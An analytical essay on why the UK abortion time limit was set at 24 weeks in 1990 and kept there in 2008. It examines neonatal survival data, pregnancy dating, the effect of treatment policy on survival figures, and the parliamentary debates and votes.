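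Parliament's limit of 24 weeks is neither the earliest age in the 1995 figures nor the age at which most babies lived. Doctors often prefer to give a range, and the British Association of Perinatal Medicine put the "threshold of viability" in developed countries between 22 and 26 weeks. A range reflects the fact that viability develops gradually, but doctors can't use it to determine the day on which an abortion becomes a crime.

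### The best hospital or the national average

Wyatt accepted Marlow's definition of viability but added the words "with optimal medical care". The addition affects which evidence is relevant, because a national study such as EPICure reflects the care that babies actually received, in good and bad hospitals.

Wyatt's own hospital, University College London Hospital, reported much better results. He told the Committee that 42% of babies born at 23 weeks and 72% of those born at 24 weeks had survived there between 1996 and 2000. The Committee found that these figures were not in the conference abstract he cited, and that they were percentages of babies admitted, including those transferred from other hospitals. Wyatt (2007), in *Supplementary memorandum from Professor John Wyatt*, explains that he reworked the figures by excluding the transfers and including the babies who had died in the delivery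 room, who were only 5 of the 69 born alive.

On the new count, 4 of 8 babies born at 22 weeks lived to their first birthday (50%), as did 6 of 13 at 23 weeks (46%), 18 of 22 at 24 weeks (82%) and 20 of 26 at 25 weeks (77%). Survival appears higher at 22 weeks than at 23, and higher at 24 than at 25, because the numbers are small. If one more of the eight babies born at 22 weeks had died, the rate would have been 38%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying survival rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 16% to 84% at 22 weeks and about 19% to 75% at 23 weeks.

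Survival rates from other units are also erratic. *Risk factors of early mortality within 72 hours of birth in neonates* reports that one unit saved 75% of the babies it resuscitated at 22 weeks between 2006 and 2015, but only 62% at 23 weeks. Even in the Trent region of England, which had 67,000 births, Marlow found that survival at 23 weeks varied almost twofold. In EPICure, no hospital had more than ten survivors.

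Chance alone is a poor explanation of the hospital's lead, because the interval for 18 of 22 starts at about 60%, far above the national 26% at 24 weeks. Better care may account for the lead, but so may differences in which patients reach a specialist hospital. A larger study from Minneapolis, which the Committee also considered, reported survival of 66% among 53 babies at 23 weeks and 81% among 97 at 24 weeks. These samples are big enough to be informative, but the rates are percentages of babies admitted, including those transferred from elsewhere. The Committee cited evidence that transferred babies are hardier, since they were fit enough to travel and survived the journey, while Wyatt cited evidence that they do worse than babies born in major centres.

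Wyatt compared using figures from the best centres to breast cancer, where people want to know both the national survival rate and what a specialist centre can achieve. This argument did not depend on his exact percentages. When he later published a study of his unit, he told The Independent (*Doubling of baby survival rates stirs abortion debate*) that such studies were "hugely important" because they showed what was possible with consistent staffing, resources and policies. The argument is strong if viability is a capacity of the fetus, because a shortage of incubators at the nearest hospital does not change that capacity.

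The Committee's chairman replied that the Government has to make policy for the whole country, not for individual units. The Committee also doubted that anyone could identify the better hospitals in advance. EPICure sorted units into five groups by how many extremely premature babies they handled, and found no difference in survival between the groups. The Trent survey also found no difference between large and small units once it excluded transfers. The Committee therefore concluded that national and regional surveys were the best basis for judging viability.

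The national figure suits a limit based on the care that the state can offer, because most women do not live near the best hospital. It is the safer guide for a criminal law that applies everywhere, though it will be slow to reflect what the leading hospitals have learned.

### Dating the pregnancy

Survival rates by week also depend on dating the pregnancy correctly. Doctors count from the first day of the last menstrual period, a convention that goes back to the nineteenth-century obstetrician Franz Naegele. Conception usually happens about two weeks later, so a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant conceived about 22 weeks ago. Many women don't remember exactly when their last period began, and an early ultrasound scan is more reliable. Marlow told the Science and Technology Committee in 2007 that early scans were accurate to within a few days, but that fifteen years earlier doctors quite often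 did not know a woman's dates with any certainty. Schuler and colleagues cite errors of up to seven days even for scans in the first three months.

An error of one week is large at this stage, because survival in EPICure more than doubled between 23 and 24 weeks. Schuler and colleagues add that survival rises with each day of pregnancy rather than jumping at the start of a new week. A baby born at 23 weeks and 6 days has nearly the same prospects as one born a day later, but a hospital that treats babies only from 24 weeks would give intensive care only to the second.

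Poor dating also distorts the survival figures. If doctors wrongly record a few babies born at 22 or 24 weeks as born at 23, the 24-week babies raise the survival rate for 23 weeks and the 22-week babies lower it. More babies are born at 24 weeks than at 22, so the recorded rate will tend to be too high. Better scans would then lower it, even if every baby fared as before. Marlow thought dating had improved dramatically between 1995 and 2006, so comparing the two years could understate medical progress in the earliest weeks.

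The law can specify how to count the weeks of a pregnancy even if the start date is uncertain. In its case over the extra day, the British Pregnancy Advisory Service argued that day 0 is not a full day and that the woman is not yet pregnant then, so at 24 weeks and 0 days she had reached 24 weeks but not exceeded them. It added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the person who might go to prison. The Government replied that day 0 is still a day, and that people count a child's age the same way, since a baby is in its first year while its age is still 0.

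Officials had been confused for years about the exact day of the limit. In 2007 a government lawyer told MPs that the 24th week was "23 weeks plus six", and in the same sentence that 24 weeks plus one was over the limit. The Committee's report then gave the limit as 24 weeks and 0 days. In 2014 the human tissue regulator needed a date for its guidance on fetal remains. The professional bodies all agreed on 23 weeks and 6 days, but the department did not tell doctors for another four years.

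The Court of Appeal followed clinical practice, mainly to provide certainty. It also considered stillbirths, which by law occur after the 24th week. If the extra day had counted towards that week, some losses that parents can register as stillbirths would have been classed as miscarriages, and some women could have lost maternity pay.

The ruling set the limit at an exact day, but the estimate of a pregnancy's age can be wrong by several days. The Abortion Act's good-faith test also covers the length of the pregnancy, so an honest error in dating does not make the abortion a crime.

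### When the line affects the survival figures

A baby born at 22 or 23 weeks will almost certainly die without intensive care, so the survival rate depends on how often doctors provide it. If doctors believe that babies below a certain age are not viable, they will rarely treat them, and the resulting deaths will make the statistics appear to confirm the belief. Eidelman (2011), in *Dilemmas in the Treatment of Premature Infants at the Borderline of Viability*, calls many reports of extremely poor survival a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason.

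Either the law or the medical profession can set the limit of viability. According to Schuler and colleagues, Swedish law in the 1960s and 1970s defined a viable fetus as one of 28 weeks, so the practical rule was not to provide care for babies born earlier. Swedish doctors now put the limit at 22 to 23 weeks. In the Netherlands, professional guidance described by the Family Planning Association set it at 24 weeks. Before that age, doctors were not to transfer the woman to a specialist centre or give steroids to help the baby, and they were to perform a caesarean only for the mother's sake. After birth, they were to concentrate on comfort. The Association cited this guidance as support for the 24-week abortion limit, but few babies born before 24 weeks could have survived under it, even if they were capable of surviving with treatment.

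The effect is easiest to see when the guidance changes. In 2008 the British Association of Perinatal Medicine advised doctors not to resuscitate babies known to be at 22 weeks. In October 2019 it advised that they could consider treatment after assessing the risks and talking to the parents. Smith and colleagues compared 2018–19 with 2020–21 in England and Wales, counting babies at 22 weeks who were alive at the onset of labour. Overall survival is the share of babies treated multiplied by the survival rate among those treated:

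| | Share treated | Survival if treated | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 11.3% | 22.0% | 2.5% |
| 2020–21 | 38.4% | 21.3% | 8.2% |

Overall survival more than tripled, while the survival rate among treated babies barely changed. On these figures, the increase came from doctors treating more babies. Doctors may also have become somewhat better at treating them, since the babies treated in the later period were smaller and less mature on average but survived at nearly the same rate. *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* reports that doctors in Japan resuscitated 85% of babies born at 22 weeks in 2018–2020, and that 63% of those survived.

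Differences in willingness to treat also appear to account for a large part of the variation in survival between hospitals, according to a 2015 finding by Rysavy and colleagues quoted in *The Denominator Matters! Lessons from Large Database Research in Neonatology*. This complicates Wyatt's argument for learning from the best centres. A hospital may save more babies because its staff are more skilled or because they try more often, and Wyatt himself named staff attitudes as a likely cause.

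The difficulty for a legislature is that *f* can depend on *T*. Suppose Parliament wants the limit to fall where half of babies survive, and doctors treat only babies who have reached that limit. If half of treated babies would survive at 23 weeks, 23 is the right limit. But if the limit starts at 24, nobody treats babies at 23 weeks, so their recorded survival stays near zero and 24 seems correct. Using the survival rate of treated babies avoids part of the problem, but doctors tend to treat the babies with the best prospects.

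British doctors did not strictly follow the 24-week abortion limit when deciding which babies to treat. In 1995 they admitted 131 of the 241 babies born alive at 23 weeks to intensive care, and 105 of the 131 died there. Low survival at 23 weeks was therefore not simply the result of doctors declining to treat. At 22 weeks they admitted only 22 of 138, too few to show how many might have survived if more had been treated.

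## Why Parliament chose 24 weeks

In 1974, a committee under the judge Elizabeth Lane recommended cutting the limit from 28 weeks to 24, the limit Parliament adopted in 1990. The Government had set up the committee to examine how the Abortion Act was working. David Steel, the Liberal MP who had steered the Act through the Commons, reminded MPs of that recommendation in the deciding debate, recorded in Hansard's *Amendment of law relating to termination*.

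When the Lane Committee chose 24 weeks in the 1970s, doctors could expect to save almost no babies born at that age. According to Hansard, a health minister in 1979 knew of only two authenticated British survivors born before 26 weeks, one at 24 weeks and the other at 24 or 25. By 1990 some babies born at 24 weeks were surviving and going home, so the chance of survival at that age was higher than when the committee chose it.

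### Bills that ran out of time

Backbench MPs tried repeatedly to write a limit into law. John Corrie, a Scottish Conservative, introduced a bill in 1979. He first planned to lower the 28-week figure in the 1929 Act, but officials warned this would cause legal trouble because the Act did not cover Scotland. He instead proposed adding a 20-week limit, with exceptions, to the 1967 Act. When the Commons debated the details in early 1980, MPs had before them amendments for 22, 24 and 27 weeks. Corrie acknowledged that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists opposed 20 weeks but would support 24.

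The case for a limit below 24 weeks drew on a letter from Professor Reynolds, who treated very premature babies at University College Hospital in London. His unit sometimes admitted babies born at 23 weeks. None had survived, but he wrote that "it is inevitable that one will, sooner or later", and that some were "very much alive at birth". Leo Abse, a Labour MP, told the House that a 24-week limit would permit the killing of living babies. He argued that their poor prospects were no defence, since none of the many murderers he had represented as a lawyer had pleaded that the victim would have died anyway.

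Supporters of 24 weeks proposed that, to keep the law up to date with medicine, a minister could lower the limit by order once a child had survived below it. Abse thought this avoided the issue, since babies were already being born alive at 23 weeks. The 1990 Act does not give ministers this power.

Five senior MPs circulated a letter during the debate claiming that "a wide agreement now exists in the House" for 24 weeks, though they admitted that neither side would be wholly satisfied. Corrie's bill still failed, as private members' bills on abortion usually did, because its opponents could use up the little time available. But 24 weeks was already the compromise figure five years before the medical report that people now credit with the change.

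### The doctors' report

In 1980 the Government asked the Royal College to set up a working party on fetal viability, with representatives from other medical and midwifery bodies. The working party published *Fetal Viability and Clinical Practice* in 1985. According to Virginia Bottomley, the Minister for Health, who summarised it for MPs in 1990, the report concluded that the age at which the law presumes a child capable of being born alive should fall from 28 weeks to 24. The College and the other bodies confirmed this advice at the end of 1987, and the College repeated it in the month of the vote.

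The working party was advising on the rebuttable presumption in the 1929 Act, but MPs quoted its report as support for a fixed limit and said little about the difference.

The doctors considered women's needs as well as survival. In a passage that Steel read out, they warned against too low a limit because women who came late for an abortion were usually those in greatest need, "the very young and socially deprived". In its 1990 statement, the College also gave its view of viability and warned that a lower limit would be unfair to women. Obstetricians know a good deal about such patients, but how much their need should count is not a medical finding, so the expert advice on 24 weeks already contained a judgement about aims.

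Bottomley passed on the recommendation without giving the survival rates behind it. Clare Short, a Labour MP, asked her to confirm that only about 15% of babies born at 24 weeks survived, many of them with brain damage. Bottomley confirmed that many very premature babies had disabilities but gave no survival rate. Short's figure was plausible, since the EPICure researchers found a survival rate of 26% among live births five years later.

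### Practice before the law

Ministers acted on the advice long before Parliament did. Kenneth Clarke, Minister for Health in the mid-1980s and Health Secretary by 1990, told private clinics that they would probably lose their licences for late abortions if they continued past 24 weeks. Charities such as the British Pregnancy Advisory Service also had to stop at 24 weeks. All 23 abortions after 24 weeks in Great Britain in 1988 took place in National Health Service hospitals. Short understood that most followed the late discovery of a severe abnormality, a ground on which the new law would still allow abortion after 24 weeks.

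Campaigners for a lower limit emphasized how few abortions took place after 24 weeks. David Alton, a Liberal Democrat, said the 24-week clause would not stop a single abortion, and Sir Bernard Braine, the longest-serving MP, called it "a fudge". The campaigners had an interest in belittling the proposal, but supporters of 24 weeks gave similar figures to show that late abortion was rare.

Scottish doctors had already lowered their limit without being told to. Frank Doran, a Labour MP and Scottish lawyer, said they had worked to 28 weeks after 1967 because that was the best medical view of viability, and had come down to 24 as medicine improved. Parliament was largely putting into law what doctors on both sides of the border already did.

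### Alton's 18 weeks

Alton had made Parliament debate the limit two years earlier with a bill to lower it to 18 weeks. According to Hansard, he opened the debate in January 1988 by citing medical advances since 1929. But none had made survival possible anywhere near 18 weeks. His case for 18 weeks was that by then a fetus had a complete skeleton, turned away from light and could feel pain, and that a woman who had felt it move would find an abortion especially traumatic. The bill made an exception only for conditions that the child could not survive.

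He openly regarded all abortion as the taking of life, and he offered to consider a different limit in committee. The bill passed its first main vote with 296 MPs in favour, a majority of 45. After about 30 hours in committee, opponents blocked it by prolonging debate until the time ran out.

Alton's allies cited the majority for his bill in a December 1988 motion pressing ministers for legislation (Hansard, *The Unborn Child*, 1988). Ministers were already planning a bill on embryo research, and the Commons authorities accepted that abortion fell within its scope. Labour's Alice Mahon objected to combining the two, and in a February 1990 motion she declared an intention to resist any attempt to use the bill to lower the limit below 28 weeks (Mahon, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology*, 1990).

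Her colleague Jo Richardson accused ministers of trying to "buy off" the MPs who brought in a restrictive bill every year. The charge had some basis. Doran quoted a newspaper interview in which Ann Widdecombe said that her side would "go away for a while" if the Government conceded a debate. Widdecombe did not deny it, and told him that a decent interval meant just that.

### The votes of 24 April 1990

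Sir Geoffrey Howe, the Leader of the House, put forward a clause with a 24-week limit on the main ground for abortion. The Government took no collective view and let MPs vote as they wished. Bottomley said Howe had started from 24 weeks because it was "perhaps the most commonly suggested limit".

MPs voted first on whether to accept the clause, then on the alternatives in what ministers called pendulum order, alternating between the lowest and highest remaining numbers and moving toward the middle. The first alternative to win would become the limit, and if all of them lost, 24 weeks would stand. Widdecombe welcomed the arrangement. She said that if MPs had worked up or down the list, they might have reached a compromise halfway before one side had tested its proposals. Richardson called it a "lottery system" and predicted that people would vote for the wrong thing by mistake.

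The first five results below come from Hansard. The sixth comes from *Abortion votes*, a page by the campaign group The Christian Institute, which lists 257 votes to 303. The page's totals for the other five votes are two higher on each side than Hansard's, evidently because they include the tellers who count the votes, so the table subtracts two from each side of the sixth result. The last column adds up figures that Braine gave for abortions in 1988.

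| Order | Proposal | For | Against | Abortions beyond that week in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the clause, with 24 weeks | 409 | 152 | 23 |
| 2 | 18 weeks instead | 165 | 375 | 6,519 |
| 3 | 28 weeks instead | 141 | 382 | 23 at most |
| 4 | 20 weeks instead | 189 | 358 | 3,113 |
| 5 | 26 weeks instead | 156 | 372 | 23 at most |
| 6 | 22 weeks instead | 255 | 301 | 1,130 |

The House rejected 28 weeks by a margin of 241 votes, 26 weeks by 216 and 22 weeks by only 46. By the sixth vote, only 22 and 24 weeks remained, so MPs chose directly between them. If 24 MPs had switched from opposing 22 weeks to supporting it, it would have become the limit in the clause.

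The margin was small enough that minor events could have changed the result. The day before the vote, the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children had posted a plastic model of a 20-week fetus to almost every MP. Andrew MacKay, a Conservative MP, said that one of the secretaries who opened the parcels had recently miscarried. He thought the mailing had alienated many undecided members, though he supported 24 weeks and so was not a neutral judge of its effect.

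Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill* (1990) lists ten divisions on the clause. In the later ones, MPs removed the 28-week limit that Howe's draft had set for serious handicap, according to The Christian Institute's *Abortion of the Handicapped vote*.

### The argument from viability

The case for the change, as most of its supporters understood it, has two premises and a conclusion:

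1. The law should protect a fetus that could survive outside the womb.
2. Survival now begins nearer to 24 weeks than to 28.
3. The line should therefore move to 24 weeks.

Short accepted all of it. She believed that a fetus had a right to live once it no longer depended on its mother, and that before then the decision about abortion belonged to the woman.

Opponents of abortion thought the first premise protected too little. Widdecombe compared two children of the same age, one in an incubator and one still in the womb. Doctors would do everything to save the first, while the law allowed them to destroy the second, and she saw no difference except that one was visible. This is a good argument for making viability the latest acceptable limit, but it does not support the 18-week limit Widdecombe voted for, because it applies only once a child can live in an incubator. To support 18 weeks,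 she relied on the claim that a fetus grows after that point but develops no further. She openly acknowledged the strategy of uniting people who opposed nearly all abortions with people who opposed only late ones, as a teetotaller might join a moderate drinker to fight drunkenness.

Others thought that protecting every fetus able to survive went too far. Teresa Gorman, a Conservative, wanted no limit and would have left the decision to the woman, her family and her doctor, even if the fetus could survive. Emma Nicholson, also a Conservative, compared the dispute over the upper limit to asking "how many angels can dance on the point of a pin". She proposed allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks with one doctor's approval, and from 12 to 24 weeks only on specified grounds such as serious handicap, rape or incest.

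MPs did not apply the premise consistently either. The House voted to allow abortion for serious handicap at any stage of pregnancy, even though a fetus with spina bifida, for example, may well be able to survive. Harriet Harman, for Labour, described a woman of 40 who had tried for ten years to have a second child. At 27 weeks doctors found that the fetus had severe spina bifida, small lungs and other defects, and she had an abortion the next day. A majority evidently thought viability counted heavily but some reasons could outweigh it.

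### Where survival began

Official sources gave two answers on the second premise, though it seems to be a plain question of fact. In January 1990 Bottomley's department told Parliament that 22 weeks was the earliest a fetus might be born alive. A few weeks before, the College had said that survival below 24 weeks was unlikely even with better technology. Widdecombe called this a contradiction, but both statements can be true because being born alive and surviving are different tests.

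Braine produced a newspaper report of a girl who had survived after being born at 22 weeks, weighing 20 ounces. Steel had argued earlier in the debate that doctors could not save "any significant number" below 24 weeks, despite an occasional case such as a baby said to have survived at 21. They disagreed about how many babies must survive at a given age for that age to count as viable. The premise is true, but it supports 24 weeks in particular only after someone has decided what chance of survival is high enough.

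Several MPs thought that the House should base the limit on future rather than current medicine. Elaine Kellett-Bowman, a Conservative, wanted a limit fit for the next ten years, and Martin Smyth, an Ulster Unionist, doubted that the House would return to the subject for twenty years. If a legislature rarely revises a number, it makes sense to allow for some progress between revisions, but it is hard to know how much. Kellett-Bowman predicted that within twenty years fetuses would be viable well before 20 weeks, which did not happen. Harman reported that doctors did not expect to keep babies of 22 weeks alive in the foreseeable future, and the EPICure figures for 1995 show that this was right for at least the next few years.

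### From viability to a limit

Even someone who accepted both premises could reject the conclusion. One reason, given by Steel, Richardson, MacKay and Harman, was that doctors would leave a margin for errors in dating the pregnancy, so a legal limit of 24 weeks would mean about 22 in practice, and a limit of 22 would mean 20 or less. On this view, a 24-week limit already protected the earliest survivors. Abse had attacked the same argument in 1980, pointing out that nothing obliged doctors to leave a margin and that an honest mistake could as easily put an abortion past the limit.

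The 1988 figures favour Abse. Private clinics already had to stop at 24 weeks, yet doctors performed 1,107 abortions at 23 or 24 weeks that year. Some of these may have been in public hospitals, which had no such instruction, but Alton had said that private clinics performed 88% of late abortions. So many abortions at 23 and 24 weeks would be hard to explain if those clinics were keeping a margin of two weeks or more.

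A second reason was that some women discovered a pregnancy or a problem late. Richardson described teenagers who had not realised they were pregnant or were afraid to say so, and a woman of 42 who had mistaken her missed periods for the menopause. Opponents replied that such cases were few. Alton had said in 1988 that girls under 16 accounted for 4.7% of late abortions, and Widdecombe added that about half of abortions after 18 weeks were on women from abroad. Small percentages show that a lower limit would harm few women in these groups, but the harm to each could still be large.

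Both sides cited a 1984 survey by the Royal College on the causes of delay. It found that one in five women who had abortions after 20 weeks had asked a doctor before 12 weeks, and Harman concluded that the health service had failed them. A. E. P. Duffy, a Labour opponent of abortion, concluded from the survey that women were late in going to the doctor. Both readings could be right, because the other four in five had not asked a doctor before 12 weeks. On Harman's reading, the remedy was faster referral, and a lower limit would have punished women for other people's delays.

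The main issue for fetal abnormality was the timing of tests. Doctors usually performed amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, at about 16 weeks, and the woman then had to wait for the result and decide. Widdecombe's side responded by agreeing to exempt severe disability from the new limit, though not from the 1929 Act. Harman argued that any tight limit in these cases could cause more abortions, because a woman with a worrying early result might end a healthy pregnancy on suspicion unless she knew she could wait for a conclusive test and still have a choice.

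Doran and Dawn Primarolo, a Labour MP, accepted that the law should not allow the abortion of a viable fetus but saw no need to set a limit in weeks. Primarolo's alternative clause would have made the doctor's judgement of viability the test throughout Great Britain. The limit would then have changed automatically as medicine advanced, but doctors would still have risked prosecution over the meaning of "viability", which judges and ministers disputed. Clarke wanted a single set of time limits because he thought two sets would be confusing in practice.

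Braine objected that a fixed limit would remove the 1929 Act's protection from a fetus of 22 or 23 weeks that could be born alive, so the conclusion weakened the protection that the premises called for. People who argued from viability alone could not fully answer him, because the benefit of a fixed limit was certainty for doctors and women, which was not part of either premise.

### How far the evidence went

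Medical evidence did most to discredit the 28-week limit. Steel, Clarke and Short had defended the 1967 Act against every earlier attack, but all three now accepted a reduction. Only 141 MPs voted to put 28 weeks in the new clause. The campaign group Right To Life UK argues in *Why was the abortion time limit reduced from 28 weeks to 24* that the 1985 report significantly motivated the change, and the debate supports the group on this point.

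The evidence distinguished much less clearly between 24 weeks and 22. Clarke said that the College had persuaded him that 24 was "the best limit to which to move now", and Steel cited a survey in The Lancet in which 75% of the College's members favoured it and only 3% favoured 18 weeks. But the survey measured which law doctors preferred, and they had reasons besides survival for preferring 24 weeks. Clarke also defended the choice of Howe's clause by saying that a more liberal text would not have started "down the middle" of the argument. At a later stage of the bill, Michael Alison, a Conservative opponent of abortion, called the April vote a choice "between alternative benchmarks" (Hansard). Three days after the vote, Harman (1990), in *Health Services And Terminations Of Pregnancy*, welcomed a "broad consensus" on time limits, though there was much broader agreement on lowering the limit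 from 28 weeks than on what the new limit should be.

More babies survived at any given week by 1990, so *f*, in the earlier notation, had changed. To update the old line strictly, Parliament would have had to find the week in 1990 at which a baby had the same chance of survival as at 28 weeks in 1929. No one proposed this, and MPs could not have done it without a survival rate for 1929. Bottomley told them only that the 28-week figure reflected the medical knowledge of its day.

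When the Lane Committee recommended a 24-week limit in 1974, almost no baby born at that stage survived. Survival had improved by 1990, so an equally cautious limit would have been lower, probably 22 weeks. MPs kept the Committee's number and accepted a higher chance that a fetus aborted just inside the limit could have lived. Improved survival explains why they lowered the limit from 28 weeks, but they stopped at 24 because they also gave weight to women who sought abortions late, to what doctors would support and to what a majority would accept.

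## Why the limit has stayed at 24 weeks

If MPs lowered the limit in 1990 because babies born earlier in pregnancy were surviving, they ought to lower it again if survival improves further, and otherwise leave it alone. In 2008 the Commons rejected four proposed lower limits. Doctors have since begun to treat many more babies born at 22 weeks, but the limit is still 24 weeks.

### The 2007 inquiry

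In 2007 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the scientific, medical and other research evidence on abortion law, but not the ethics. Its *Summary* (2007) explains that members did not recommend how MPs should vote, because research evidence is only one of the things legislators take into account.

The main question was whether survival had improved since 1990. Neil Marlow, one of the EPICure researchers, thought the 1995 survival rates were becoming out of date. In the Trent region, survival among babies admitted to intensive care had risen to 40% at 24 weeks but had improved little for babies born earlier. Results from EPICure 2, his team's study of babies born in England in 2006, were still unpublished, but the Science and Technology Committee heard that survival had improved considerably at 24 and 25 weeks. The British Association of Perinatal Medicine told the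 committee that survival below 24 weeks was very similar in 1995 and 2006, at roughly 10 to 15%.

The Committee found "no good evidence" that viability had improved significantly since Parliament last set the limit, and "some good evidence" that it had not. It invited MPs to decide how much viability should count, and did not conclude that 24 weeks was right.

Members also considered two arguments for a lower limit that did not depend on survival. The first was that a fetus might feel pain before 24 weeks. They accepted that it reacts to harmful stimuli but found no sign that it consciously feels pain at that stage. They based this partly on the fact that the nerve fibres that carry the signals do not reach the outer layer of the brain until about 26 weeks. The second argument was based on new moving ultrasound images, in which a fetus of 12 weeks seems to kick and leap. Members thought the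 images were useful for finding abnormalities but were not evidence of awareness.

In 1990, Dawn Primarolo wanted the legal test to be the doctor's judgement of viability, with no fixed number of weeks. By 2007 she was a health minister, and she defended the fixed limit in her evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Examination of Witnesses*, 2007). She said the Government had no view of its own, but her department was content with 24 weeks. She argued that viability "cannot continually be pushed back in weeks", however much care improves, because it depends on development, for instance of the lungs. If she was right, the limit was close to the earliest point at which a fetus could survive, and there would be little reason to keep reviewing it.

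The full EPICure 2 results were not published until 2012, in Costeloe, Hennessy and colleagues' *Short term outcomes after extreme preterm birth in England*. They gave less support to the 24-week limit than the early findings had. Of babies born alive at 23 weeks, 19% survived in 2006, compared with 11% in the 1995 study. Among babies admitted to intensive care at 23 weeks, survival rose by 9.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 19. The researchers could not quite rule out no change, so the Committee was entitled to say that it had no good evidence of improvement at 23 weeks, but its suggestion that there was good evidence against an improvement now looks too strong.

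The Committee also gave little weight to the improvement in survival at 24 weeks, which is relevant to a 24-week limit. In 1995, 26% of babies born alive at 24 weeks survived. By 2006, the rate was 40% at 24 weeks and 19% at 23 weeks. Assuming that survival rises evenly between those ages, keeping the limit at the age where 26% survive would have meant moving it about five days earlier. That change is small, but it would have followed even if survival at 23 weeks had not improved.

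### The minority report

Two Conservative members, Nadine Dorries and Bob Spink, wrote an alternative report, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Formal minutes* (2007) reproduce in full. They complained that 13 of the 18 witnesses favoured a more liberal law and argued that EPICure was a poor basis for setting a limit. Some of their objections repeated John Wyatt's case for looking at the best hospitals, but two of the objections went further.

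A baby born at 23 weeks has usually been born early because something is wrong with the baby or the mother, whereas most aborted fetuses would have been born healthy. Dorries and Spink concluded that survival rates for premature babies are a misleading guide to whether an aborted fetus could have survived. This is a good point, though no survey can settle it because doctors don't deliver healthy fetuses at 23 weeks. But it was just as true in 1990, so it suggests that survival figures always understate viability, not that viability had changed since Parliament last voted.

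They also objected that EPICure had itself become a guide to practice. They cited press reports in which a leading neonatal paediatrician blamed low survival at 23 weeks partly on doctors "not trying hard enough". Later events at 22 weeks strengthened this objection.

Where experts disagreed about pain and viability, Dorries and Spink wanted the Committee to give the fetus the benefit of the doubt until a consensus emerged. That is a decision about who should bear the risk when the evidence is uncertain, and a woman who needs a late abortion could ask for the benefit of the doubt too. Dorries and Spink didn't propose a new number of weeks. They also wanted the Committee to delete all unpublished findings, which would have removed EPICure 2 but also the survival rates from University College London Hospital, some of the best evidence for their own side. When Spink put the draft to a vote,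 six members opposed it and only he supported it. The minutes list Dorries as present but not as voting.

### The votes of May 2008

Another government bill on embryo research gave Parliament the opportunity to change the limit, as one had in 1990. Less than a week before the debate, the *British Medical Journal* published a study suggesting that survival below 24 weeks had not improved in a decade. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The viability of fetuses and the abortion debate* (2008) notes a claim that the finding destroyed the case for a lower limit.

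Defenders of 24 weeks appealed to women's interests as well as to fetal survival. Four days before the vote, the Labour MP Chris McCafferty tabled the motion *24-Week Abortion Time Limit* (House of Commons, 2008). It began with the women whom a lower limit would force to give birth against their will. It then noted that "many people" considered viability to be the basis of the limit, and quoted the Committee's finding that viability had not changed. An MP who accepted only one of these arguments could still vote to keep the limit at 24 weeks.

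On 20 May 2008, MPs held free votes on the proposed abortion limits, starting with the lowest. The House of Commons' *Commons Journal 264* (2008) gives the official counts, and the Christian Institute's *Abortion time limit amendments* shows which limit each count was for. The table lists these counts alongside those from the 1990 votes on limits below 24 weeks.

| Proposed limit | 1990, for and against | 2008, for and against |
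|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | No vote | 71 to 393 |
| 16 weeks | No vote | 84 to 387 |
| 18 weeks | 165 to 375 | No vote |
| 20 weeks | 189 to 358 | 190 to 332 |
| 22 weeks | 255 to 301 | 233 to 304 |

Between 1990 and 2008, the government and much of the Commons' membership changed, but support for a 20-week limit grew by only one vote. Babies born at 20 weeks did not survive in either year, so the MPs who voted for that limit must have had a reason other than survival. Dorries, who proposed it in 2008, said there came a point when "this baby has a right to life", according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer.

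The MPs most likely to have followed the survival figures are those who, like the Conservative David Davis, backed 22 weeks but not 20. The 22-week limit won 66 more votes than the 20-week limit in 1990 and 43 more in 2008. These are only rough measures of the group's size, because different numbers of MPs took part in each vote, but they suggest that it was small and had shrunk. That fits the evidence in 2008, when the Committee had just told MPs that survival below 24 weeks had not improved. Primarolo told the House that no scientific evidence required a change, and the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, agreed. 4ni's *MPs Dismiss Abortion Time Limit Changes* (2008) reports that three of his Cabinet ministers nevertheless backed the lowest limit proposed.

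Commentators disagreed about what the House had decided. *Viability and the Law* (2008), from the Heythrop Institute, a Catholic research centre, argued that viability had been irrelevant to the dispute and had turned out to be "a hostage to fortune", since campaigners who rest their case on survival figures will lose when the figures go against them. Ann Furedi, who ran the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, wrote in Spiked (2008) that abortion politics in Parliament was "about pragmatism more than principle", with each side accepting that it could not win everything and fighting over where to put the boundary.

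Dorries argued again for a 20-week limit in October 2012. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Induced Abortion* (2012), she pointed out that 18 years had passed between the 1990 and 2008 votes. The Abortion Act does not require Parliament to review the limit, so a change needs an MP willing to propose it, a suitable bill and time for a vote.

### Care from 22 weeks

The strongest medical case for a lower limit came after these votes. In 2019 the British Association of Perinatal Medicine, whose evidence had helped to defend 24 weeks in 2007, issued *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation*, the framework that led many more doctors to treat babies born at 22 weeks. Doctors using it estimate each baby's risk of death or severe disability, starting from gestational age and adjusting for other factors that affect survival, including what the hospital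 can offer. They should usually provide comfort care if the risk is above 90%, let the parents' wishes guide the decision if it is between 50 and 90%, and normally treat the baby if it is below 50%.

Under the framework, a baby born at 22 weeks with several factors in its favour can fall into the middle group, along with most babies born at 23 weeks. Doctors had replaced a cut-off in weeks with something much closer to a standard, while Parliament kept its fixed limit.

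The framework also gave parents approximate survival rates for babies who receive active care: three in ten at 22 weeks, four in ten at 23 and six in ten at 24. About one in three survivors has a severe disability at 22 weeks, one in four at 23 and one in seven at 24. In 1995, survival among babies admitted to intensive care was 9% at 22 weeks, 20% at 23 and 33% at 24. The newer rates also count babies who receive active care but die before they reach intensive care, which would make those rates lower than if they covered only babies admitted to intensive care.

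Survival rates among all live births provide a check because they include the babies doctors chose not to treat. Smith and colleagues found that 12% of babies born alive at 22 weeks in 2020–21 survived, about the same as the rate at 23 weeks in 1995. Much of the gain at 22 weeks came from doctors' willingness to treat, as Dorries and Spink had suspected, though they were writing about 23 weeks.

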